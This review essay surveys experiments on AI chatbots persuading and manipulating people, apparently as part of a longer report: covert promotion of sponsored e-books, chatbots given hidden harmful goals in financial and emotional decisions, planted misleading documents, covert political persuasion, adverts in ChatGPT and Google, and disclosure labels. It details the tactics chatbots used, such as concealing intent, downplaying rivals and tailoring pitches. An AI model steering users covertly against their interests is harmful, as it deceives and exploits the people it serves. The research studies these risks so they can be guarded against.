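*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each person browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, with an average price of $7.40, and chose one to receive after the study. The software marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored. Because these books were picked at random, they were on average as good and as relevant as the others, so any preference for them had to come from how the system promoted them.

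Some participants used an ordinary search engine, which moved the sponsored books to the top of each page of results without saying so. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek v3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 or Qwen3 235b. There were four versions of the chatbot:

- Placement: the chatbot showed sponsored books first, with their original descriptions.
- Persuasion: the layout was the same, but the chatbot had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books.
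- Persuasion with a warning: the researchers also told people that the chatbot would promote some products, and put a "Sponsored" label on them.
- Concealed persuasion: the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
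| Chat, placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat, persuasion with a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

The chatbot's words mattered far more than the order of books on the screen. Replacing search with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first added only 4.4 points, which may be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to argue for those books added another 34.4 points. This second comparison isolates the effect of that instruction, because the two chatbots had the same layout and the researchers randomly assigned people to them during the same week. The five models were about equally persuasive.

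The warning and labels reduced the share of people choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Given the margin of error, the true reduction could be anything from nothing to about 12 points, so the warning and labels may have had some effect. Even a 12-point reduction would leave almost half of people choosing a sponsored book. The researchers tested the warning and concealment versions in February 2026, about two weeks after the others, so these comparisons involve people recruited at different times.

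### How the chatbots sold the books

The chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They were much more likely to praise the sponsored book in superlatives and connect it to the reader's tastes, and much more likely to attach caveats to its rivals or describe them flatly. They rarely invented anything outright. The saver's chatbot could favour the managed fund in the same way, by writing a warm paragraph about it and remarking that the index fund "won't suit everyone".

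Downplaying the alternatives may have worked better than praising the sponsored book. Readers were most likely to choose the sponsored book when the chatbot hedged about the other books or said little about them. Connecting the sponsored book to the reader's tastes also predicted success, but less strongly. These are only correlations, since the chatbots chose their own tactics. For example, a reader who describes their tastes at length makes it easier for the chatbot to connect the book to them, and may also be more open to suggestions.

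That correlation is the experiment's closest measure of a gain from tailoring. None of the versions varied the information the model had about the person, so it is unknown how much of the 61.2% came from tailoring the sales pitch to the reader.

Concealment made the chatbots less persuasive because they toned down these tactics. For example, they still linked sponsored books to the reader's tastes more often than unsponsored ones, but the gap fell from 65 points to 33. People still chose sponsored books about twice as often as they would have by chance.

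The successful style also differed from the one that worked in political conversations, where chatbots were most persuasive when they supplied many facts. Descriptions of sponsored books used less analytical language than descriptions of other books. This may be because choosing a book depends largely on taste, while a political argument depends more on evidence.

### Whether people noticed or changed their minds

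After choosing a book, participants said whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. The detection accuracy in the table is the average share of those answers that were correct, counting people who noticed no bias as zero. Only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. Detection accuracy was therefore low mainly because most people noticed no bias.

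Accuracy was only 35.1% even among people who received a warning. Salvi and colleagues suggest that these people may have read "Sponsored" as a fact about the book without concluding that the chatbot's advice was biased.

The researchers then let everyone swap their book for a dollar. The share who kept the book ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across groups, with no significant differences between them. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had produced genuine conviction. A more cautious conclusion is that people who had been steered valued their books about as much as other participants did, and that neither valued them very much. About two thirds of participants gave up their book for a dollar, and in a pilot nearly everyone did so for two dollars.

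Finally, the researchers explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and offered the same swap again. The share of people keeping their book hardly changed in the search group, but it fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall was just as large among people who had received the warning, so they evidently learned something from the explanation that they had not learned from the labels.

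Someone choosing a pension might resist a sales pitch more than someone choosing a book, or might rely on the chatbot more because pensions are harder to judge. The experiment can't show which. Its random sponsorship also kept the harm small, because the chatbots promoted books that matched the person's request, while a real shop would have reason to promote whatever earned it the most. The researchers told the chatbots to promote books, so the results show what a company could do with these models, but not what any company's assistant does.

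### Steering people towards harmful options

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the chatbots promoted options that would have been bad for the user. Each of the 233 participants considered either three imaginary financial situations, such as buying a fitness tracker, or three emotional ones, such as a conflict with a close friend.

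Every situation had one good option and three bad ones. For purchases, the bad options were a product with signs of a scam, one over budget, and one with a low initial price but ongoing fees. For emotional problems, they were avoidance, venting and self-blame. Participants rated all four options, talked to a GPT-4o chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

The neutral chatbot had instructions to help the user. The manipulative chatbot had a hidden target and a scoring system that gave it 100 points if the user chose the target, 50 for another bad option and none for the good one. A third chatbot had the same goal and scoring, plus a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

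About 61% of financial decisions shifted for the worse with the manipulative chatbot, and 60% with the one that had the list of tactics. For the neutral chatbot, the results section gives 28% and the abstract gives 36%, but the reported effect sizes fit the lower figure. In the emotional situations, the figures were 42% for each manipulative chatbot and 13% for the neutral one. With the neutral chatbot, 32% of financial decisions shifted for the better, compared with about 5% with the others.

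The list of tactics added little, which suggests that a company wouldn't need to know any psychology to make a chatbot manipulative. Sabour and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that a hidden objective is enough, because the chatbot without the list was also told to consider the user's emotions and the vulnerabilities associated with their personality. The list may have made the manipulation easier to spot. In the financial situations, 29% of people who talked to the chatbot with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 13% for the one without it.

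The measure of harm is fairly broad, because it counts switching from one bad option to another as a shift for the worse. Participants were playing a role with no money at stake, and they rated the options instead of buying anything. For ethical reasons, the researchers excluded people with physical or mental illnesses, so the results may understate how easily a chatbot could steer someone who is unwell.

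An operator can also mislead people by tampering with what an assistant reads. *The Illusion of Choice* describes a test of assistants that look up documents before answering. The researchers planted misleading documents and told the assistants to present the evidence with a slant. In an artificial task with known right answers, this reduced the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 percentage points. AI agents deciding on people's behalf became up to 28 percentage points less accurate, so delegating a purchase to an agent wouldn't remove the risk.

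### Does a profile make the steering stronger?

Sabour and colleagues gave all three chatbots the user's scores on a short personality questionnaire, so their experiment can't show whether the scores helped. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) varied whether the model received a profile of the user's demographics, values and personality. They had 1,035 people in the US and the UK ask GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters such as money, health and relationships. In some groups, the model had a hidden goal that was bad for the user, such as encouraging them to spend more or to depend on the chatbot.

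When the hidden goal was harmful, people's beliefs moved towards it by 10.38 points on a 100-point scale with a profile and by 9.70 points without one. The difference of 0.68 points has a margin of error of roughly 4.6 points either way. The experiment therefore found that hidden goals influence people, but it found no gain from tailoring and could have missed a gain of several points. Shen and colleagues measured agreement with statements related to the goal, not what people bought, and only one of their five types of goal was commercial.

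### Layouts, defaults and sets of options

The saver's app can also change which funds appear, how many, and which one is preselected. The AFM lists several ways companies can tailor such features to a person. A shop can show fewer options to customers who seem short of time, preselect the payment method they used before, or skip questions whose answers it already knows.

The evidence that such changes work is mostly indirect. The AFM cites research in which banks alerted customers who were about to overdraw their accounts, and fewer customers incurred penalties. This is a sensible kind of personalisation, but the finding doesn't show how much better a well-timed alert works than one sent to everybody at the start of the month. In another study, customers clicked more on WhatsApp video adverts that reflected their previous purchases, but more clicks don't necessarily mean more purchases.

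The idea of redesigning a whole website for each visitor is older than today's language models. The AFM cites studies by Hauser and colleagues (2009, 2014) and by Liberali and Ferecatu (2022) on adjusting a site's design to visitors' characteristics and clicks, which marketers call website morphing. For example, an investment site might switch to a version with more figures and less text for a visitor who opens every chart. Morphing sites were forerunners of generative interfaces, but they adapted designs that people had prepared. The AFM cites these studies as evidence that such adjustment is technically possible, which doesn't establish how much it changes what people buy.

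The e-book experiment suggests that putting an item first may not achieve much when people are comparing options. Defaults could have larger effects because they work on people who aren't comparing anything. Shoppers in the earlier dark-pattern test avoided preselected options less than half of the time. This shows that defaults are powerful, but not that personalising them adds much. If most savers keep whatever is preselected, preselecting the managed fund for everyone may sell almost as much as choosing a default for each saver.

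There is no good evidence yet on how interfaces generated for one person affect what that person buys. Google's test of generated pages measured which pages raters preferred, and none of the shopping experiments described here let a model design the page. It is therefore unknown whether a page built for one saver would sell more than the best single page built for all savers.

Financial firms still make little use of personalised layouts. Some crypto apps have a "pro" version with more features, and some apps let customers rearrange their own accounts. Firms told the AFM that the order and structure of information are technically harder to personalise than messages. The AFM found that not every firm seemed fully aware that such design choices steer customers.

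### Advertising in ChatGPT and Google

ChatGPT has carried adverts since February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company chooses them by matching what advertisers submit to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the adverts the user has interacted with. Someone looking for recipes might see an advert for a meal kit. OpenAI personalises by selecting from adverts that advertisers supply.

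ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. By October, its adverts were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The adverts appear only on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. Advertisers can aim for purchases instead of clicks and target "custom audiences", according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). OpenAI has also made its integration with Shopify, which runs online shops for other businesses, available internationally (Schwartz, *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads*, 2026).

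*Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google extended adverts in AI Mode to ten more countries in October and began showing them after follow-up questions in the US. If someone asks about laptops and then for models under $1,000, an advert can appear beside the second answer as well. Google told advertisers that AI Mode queries are on average three times as long as traditional searches, which gives it more information for choosing adverts. In November, *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026) noted that US advertisers can't opt out of these placements. Google is also preparing to put adverts in the Gemini app and to use conversations to identify what people may want to buy, according to *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026).

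Both companies say they label adverts clearly. OpenAI also promises that adverts are separate from ChatGPT's answers and do not influence them, that advertisers never see people's conversations, and that users can control how the company personalises their adverts.

The e-book experiment suggests that keeping adverts out of the answers matters a great deal. Sponsored books did only slightly better than chance when the chatbot displayed them first, but far better when it argued for them. A separate advert beside an impartial answer is closer to displaying a book first. The comparison isn't exact, because a ChatGPT advert has its own sales copy and OpenAI matches it to the conversation, while the researchers picked their sponsored books at random.

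Outsiders can't easily check whether a company keeps this promise because, as Salvi and colleagues point out, such systems are hard to audit without access to their objectives and logs. The temptation to weaken the separation will also grow with the revenue, which had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) repeats the promise, but also says that the company will explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users in ChatGPT. This could make the separation harder for users to see, even if answers contain no paid recommendations.

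The promise also covers only the answer, so someone who tells ChatGPT about their debts could get impartial advice next to an advert for a loan that the software selected because of what they had just said. OpenAI says it assesses whether a conversation is suitable for advertising and tries to keep adverts out of emotionally vulnerable contexts (*OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). How well this works depends on how reliably the software recognises such contexts.

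There is little public evidence about how much these adverts change what people buy. OpenAI has publicised a figure from WeightWatchers, which paid 15.3% less per sale credited to a ChatGPT advert than its average for search adverts. But some of those customers might have signed up anyway, and the figure doesn't compare personalised adverts with adverts that everyone sees.

A promise to keep adverts out of the chatbot's answers would do little to protect the saver. The firm that sells the managed fund also owns the investment app's chatbot, so it can promote the fund in those answers without an outside advertiser paying.

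## Do the effects appear in everyday use and over time?

AI persuasion has had much smaller effects in everyday use than in experiments, and most of the change seen in experiments fades within months. Researchers usually pay people to discuss a chosen topic with a chatbot for several minutes. In ordinary life people seldom raise that topic, and a chatbot that keeps bringing it up may annoy them. However, the only large field experiment described here concerns one political issue, so its results may not generalise well to a shop or an investment app.

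### AI against debaters and canvassers

The strongest controlled results come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). The researchers analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of these, a participant rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, exchanged text messages with a partner for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the partner was a person or an AI model.

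AI moved opinions further than every group of human persuaders. It led 132 ordinary online workers by 8.2 points, 19 professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9, and the 87 best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6. It also led 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

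The researchers then tried to close the gap by letting 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coached debaters still trailed by 4.1 points. But the AI's lead over them disappeared when the researchers made it write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them, as the debaters did. Normally it sent 294 words almost at once. The restriction also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, which fits the earlier finding that chatbots persuade partly by supplying a lot of information. The AI's lead may therefore depend on people being willing to read long replies, as these participants were paid to do.

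AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The canvassers had to type and might do better or worse face to face.

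None of these experiments measured a gain from tailoring.

### Conversations about candidates

Opinions about candidates moved less than opinions about policies. Lin and colleagues, whose test of tailored answers found no significant advantage, ran experiments around three national elections, published in *Nature* in December 2025. In the American experiment, more than 2,300 people rated their support for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris out of 100, then talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that backed one of them. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, people whose chatbot backed the opposing candidate moved by an average of almost four points in one direction and about 2.3 in the other. Chatbots that backed a person's own candidate had little effect.

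*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, points out that these shifts are larger than the average effect of political advertising, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. The chatbots were more persuasive when they discussed policy than when they discussed the candidate's personality.

A shift of a few points in support may not change how someone votes. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 out of 100 still strongly prefers the other candidate. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The effects might not recur in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

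### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot app with web search, voice and other familiar features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. The participants used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. People who already used another assistant could bring over a summary of their preferences. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

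- The covert group had a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody. It could do this briefly, at most once per conversation, and only when the person was already discussing something related, such as jobs or taxes.
- The control group had the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The open-persuasion group also had the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. In the final survey, they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

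Participants in every group earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject.

Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.49 points, about ten times as much. In standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36. The researchers also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in a referendum. The covert arguments would have changed the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The margin of error for the covert arguments runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so their true effect on such a vote could be zero.

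### Was the problem a lack of exposure?

Velez and colleagues explain that people must first see a persuasive message, which rarely happens in ordinary use. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the subject. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page, and that share rose to 60% by the end of the study.

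Their figures allow a test of this explanation. Being in the covert group made a person 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on the people the message reached. If those people had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. Lack of exposure therefore explains a drop from 0.36 to 0.18, but something else has to explain the much larger proportional drop from 0.18 to 0.034.

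The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings each person would give the chatbot to persuade them. The third predicted to give the most openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third predicted to give the fewest, but the first group's opinions moved no further.

One likely reason is that the covert messages were short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open one. Another likely reason is that the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had last read an argument days or weeks earlier. Among people whose conversations had given the chatbot a chance to mention basic income in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect on those who received its messages was 0.14. These people may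 differ from the rest in other ways, so this only suggests that fading played a part. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. Nobody therefore knows how much of the 0.36 effect lasted.

An earlier test in the same app supports the idea that it matters whether people discuss the subject. The researchers paid participants to talk about social media with the chatbot, which was instructed either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, five times the covert effect on basic income.

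#### How far the result applies

In some ways the experiment made persuasion easier than usual. The researchers chose an issue on which few Americans have fixed views and which comes up naturally in conversations about work and money. In this app, economic problems appeared in 1.8% of conversations, compared with 0.04% for abortion. The payments also encouraged people to use the chatbot often.

In other ways, a determined company could do more, such as training a model to be persuasive, giving it less cautious instructions, or slanting its answers on many subjects at once. It might lose customers by doing so, because even the cautious version aroused some suspicion. The covert group rated the app as more biased than the control group did and was less willing to keep using it, though these differences were only about 0.12 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and the two groups sent about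 the same number of messages. The participants also knew that the study might expose them to persuasion, which may have put them on guard.

The experiment doesn't measure a gain from tailoring, because no group received covert arguments that ignored the person's views.

The saver's case is different because people open an investment app to think about money, so its chatbot can mention the managed fund without waiting for the subject to come up. Participants in the e-book experiment had likewise all come to choose a book. The eight-week result is therefore good evidence about a general assistant that slips politics into other conversations, but much weaker evidence about a seller's own chatbot.

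### What it costs to reach a voter

The political scientist John Zaller argued that people must receive a message before they can accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to compare chatbots with political adverts by their cost per persuaded voter. This is the cost of reaching one person divided by the share of people reached who change their minds.

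To estimate that share, the researchers tried to persuade people that undocumented immigrants should be able to pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. A chatbot and a three-minute video each raised support by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points a month later. The researchers then tried three ways of getting people to talk to a chatbot, and compared their cost with that of YouTube adverts that viewers can't skip.

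| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media advert inviting people to chat | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for chatting | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

The chatbots look cheaper only because of an assumption in the third column. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of a video advert's effect in an experiment would survive in real life, where people pay less attention. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, and assumed that the chatbot would keep its whole effect. If adverts keep 14%, they cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Chatbots would cost about $340 to $530 if they also kept only 14%. The researchers acknowledge that their assumptions may favour the chatbot,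 and the estimates don't establish which method is cheaper. The estimates also count people as "persuaded voters" if they agree with a policy on immigration, which may not affect their vote.

Reaching enough people is a clearer obstacle. About 8,250 people saw the advert offering payment, but only 73, fewer than 1%, sent the chatbot at least two messages. The survey panel had about 110,000 active American users, and a chatbot that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500, or 5%.

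Newer models are better at getting people to accept a message. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), four models from 2025 raised support on the same immigration question by an average of 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advert. If that advantage lasted, it would cut the cost per persuaded voter by about a third, but it wouldn't make people more willing to start a conversation with a model. The study also qualifies the earlier finding about facts, because telling the models to use information made no clear difference overall and made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

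### How long the effects last

Several of these studies questioned people again later. The last column gives the share of the original effect that remained.

| Study | What the conversation was about | Time between measurements | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues | Social media | Three weeks | 60% |
| Lin and colleagues | Election candidates | One month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 707 British political issues | One month | At least 36% |
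| Chen and colleagues | Immigration (three questions combined) | Five weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | British policies, against expert persuaders | Five to ten months | 14% |

The studies used different topics, questions and models, so the rows can't be read as a single effect changing over time. Still, a substantial part of the effect seems to last for weeks, but little of it seems to last for most of a year. In the study with expert persuaders, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, the researchers gave participants another £1. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it people donated.

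The fading of a persuasive effect matters less when people act at once. A voter who changes their mind in March can change it back before voting in November, but a saver who buys the managed fund during a chat will keep paying the fee until they sell, even if their enthusiasm fades within weeks.

Most of the follow-ups also measure the effect of a single conversation. Repeated conversations might sustain or strengthen an effect. The weekly surveys in the eight-week experiment showed no sign of this, but the doses were so small that the experiment was a weak test.

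### Five days of personalised advice

Repeated use could also change how people regard the chatbot, which might make them more receptive to it later. Google DeepMind researchers tested this in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). For five days, 992 participants discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot had no personal information and forgot each conversation. A second group's had summaries of the previous days' conversations. A third's had a profile based on a long questionnaire about each participant's character, circumstances and interests.

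In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot over the five days. They also rated it as more competent and useful, described their conversations as more intimate, and became more willing to follow its advice. Personalisation had no significant effect on closeness, regret about sharing information, or how creepy people found the chatbot. It also didn't make people accept more impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. The researchers attribute the shared changes to repeated use. That is plausible, but every group talked to a chatbot, so some of the change could come from answering the same questions every day.

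Some differences did follow personalisation:

- After the first day, both personalised groups were less inclined to follow the advice than the group without personalisation. The questionnaire group largely caught up later. On that day the memory-based chatbot had nothing to remember, so its instructions about how to personalise may have put people off.
- People whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations increased the amount of personal information they revealed faster than the others did. They didn't describe their conversations as more intimate, so they may not have noticed.
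- By the end, the questionnaire group was more comfortable asking human experts for advice than the group without personalisation was. In the other two groups, comfort with asking people for advice had fallen.

Akbulut and colleagues didn't try to change anyone's opinions or purchases, so their trial can't show whether personalisation makes persuasion more effective over time. Its result about memory is probably the most relevant to the saver. An app that remembers past chats might learn more about its users even if they don't like or trust it more than other apps.

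Attachment could also solve the exposure problem, since people who enjoy talking to a chatbot come back to it. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes longer studies at the UK AI Security Institute in which people came to want more AI companionship while enjoying it less.

### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns had begun to use conversational AI before the US midterm elections in November 2026. In their study of expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues say that campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. They cite a July report by the American broadcaster NPR and a case study by Convos on an election to Wisconsin's Supreme Court. They don't say how many voters had these conversations or whether any changed their vote. A campaign can text voters first instead of waiting for them to raise politics, but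 it still needs them to reply.

More is known about how often voters brought up elections themselves. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations, asked for a recommendation on how to vote. A wider category that included public policy and social issues made up 5.75%. In the researchers' own app, about 0.7% of conversations during the eight weeks concerned the midterms. All these figures predate the election by more than a month, and people may have asked more as it approached. Even a small percentage can mean many conversations when hundreds of millions of people use chatbots.

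### Is the influence overrated or just hard to see?

There are several arguments that AI's real-world influence is overrated. Velez and colleagues note that researchers were finding larger persuasion effects in experiments than in real life long before chatbots existed. People have limited attention, often avoid politics and also hear from the other side. Rival campaigns can use the same models, which may partly cancel out their effects. The UK AI Security Institute, which has tested AI persuasion on tens of thousands of people, said in December 2025 that there was little evidence so far of large-scale malicious AI persuasion, though it thought this might change.

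The opposing case is that covert influence leaves little evidence. In Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg says that millions of AI agents already talk covertly to people on social media and elsewhere, and that the effects have gone largely unmeasured. He gives no data for this there, but small effects are hard to detect. Velez and colleagues controlled the chatbot, assigned people at random and kept every conversation, and they still couldn't tell a 1-point change in votes from no change. An outsider couldn't identify such a change from an election result, although a single point can decide a close race.

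Velez and colleagues reply that a covert persuader has to put its arguments in its answers, so auditors could find them by sending a chatbot the same questions over time. This should work for a crude instruction that applies to everyone. It would work less well if the system tried to persuade only certain kinds of people, because an auditor would need a convincing profile to get the answers those people get.

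The one direct test of whether general-purpose assistants influence people's politics found very little effect, which favours the view that this influence is overrated. Nobody has published a comparable test for selling. Companies may already know more, because they can show different versions of a chatbot to randomly chosen customers and compare the sales.

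## Does disclosure protect people?

Disclosure only partly protects people from AI persuasion, and how much depends on what it tells them. In a British experiment, telling people that they were talking to an AI did not measurably change how far a chatbot moved their opinions, but telling them that the chatbot had instructions to change their minds roughly halved the effect. Advert labels and personalisation warnings have so far done little to reduce influence.

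### Four different facts

A company can disclose that a message comes from an AI, that somebody paid for it, that it is personalised, or that it is meant to persuade. These facts are useful for different things, and none of them implies the others. For example, the commission ranking in the saver's app involves payment but no personalisation, and an AI can write an impartial summary.

| Fact | What the saver's app might say | What the saver could do with it |
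|---|---|---|
| The source is AI | "An AI wrote this message." | Check its claims, and not mistake it for a person's experience |
| The content is sponsored | "We earn a commission on this fund." | Discount the recommendation and look elsewhere |
| The content is personalised | "You're seeing this because you mentioned climate change." | Correct the profile, or ask what other customers see |
| It aims to persuade | "This chatbot has instructions to sell you the managed fund." | Look for what it leaves out, argue back or leave |

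### "AI-generated" labels

For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o about one of four policies, such as paying salaries to college athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest nothing. All three groups read the same text for each policy.

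The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this effect by only 0.11 points compared with no label, with a margin of error of about 1.85 points either way, although 94.6% of the people who saw the label believed it. The label also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the message was. Older people, however, responded about 3 points less favourably to messages labelled as AI-written than to those labelled as human-written.

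Earlier studies had suggested a larger penalty. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one study in which people disliked GPT-3's vaccine messages when the messages were labelled as AI, and another in which people judged arguments less persuasive if they thought an AI had written them. Both results concern how people rated the messages, not whether they changed their minds.

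Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested labels in live conversations. They had 1,500 British adults exchange two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no disclosure. Another group first saw a card they couldn't dismiss for ten seconds, explaining that the chatbot was an AI, and then a banner throughout the chat. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points without the label and 13.1 points with it. The researchers could rule out an effect of the label larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

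One possible reason is that the label gave people no new information. At least 98% of every group, including the one that saw no label, said they had talked to an AI. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the label also made no difference in the American experiment, where only 31% of the unlabelled readers thought an AI had written their message. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that factual, logical messages are credible whoever wrote them. A label might do more to weaken a message that sounded like a personal story.

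### Can an AI label make people easier to persuade?

Some research suggests that disclosure can make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people described AI as having no real opinions or only fixed ones, so participants in the experiments may have seen little point in trying to change its mind.

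*Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025) describes four experiments in which people were more open to a message they disagreed with if they believed it came from an AI rather than a human. They considered the AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them. Some of the human sources were easy to distrust, such as a social media influencer and an advocacy group, but people also thought ChatGPT less biased than an expert on the topic. The experiments mostly measured how receptive people felt, and provided only preliminary evidence that they changed their minds. Tormala told Walsh (2025), in *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, that the same openness could help misinformation spread.

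It could also be expensive for the saver. Someone who assumes an AI has no interest in persuading them may not consider that the provider earns €4 whenever its chatbot sells the managed fund.

The debates between people and GPT-4 offer weaker support. According to *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people who thought they had debated an AI had 37.4% higher odds of moving towards their opponent's view. But they guessed after the debate, and some may have concluded that their opponent was an AI because it argued so well.

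Other experiments contradict the idea. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), people debated a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with a chatbot. Their confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points when they knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they believed it was a human. They considered the AI less neutral than the supposed human, but there was no clear difference in how much they argued back. The gap may be overstated, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and sceptical people may also be harder to persuade. Another experiment on conspiracy beliefs, with 955 participants, found no difference between an AI and a supposed human expert (PsyPost).

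This may be partly because people have different ideas of what an AI is. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, note that one user may regard an answer as expert knowledge while another regards it as a scripted corporate message. They also found, in transcripts of people defending conspiracy theories against a chatbot, that some dismissed the chatbot as naive, including one who complained that it believed anything in writing.

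Most of these experiments also compare an AI with a human, whereas a labelling rule replaces no label with an AI label. The risk that a label increases influence therefore applies mainly where people would otherwise think they were dealing with a person. In an app where the chatbot is obviously an AI, the label probably has no effect.

### Adverts inside a chatbot's answers

Labelling adverts is harder when they are part of a chatbot's answer. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that inferred a user's interests from the conversation and worked a suitable product into its replies. They gave 179 people one of three versions: no adverts, unlabelled adverts, or adverts with a small "Sponsored" link below the reply. Clicking the link showed why the user was seeing the advert, which products the chatbot had promoted, and the profile it had built of the user.

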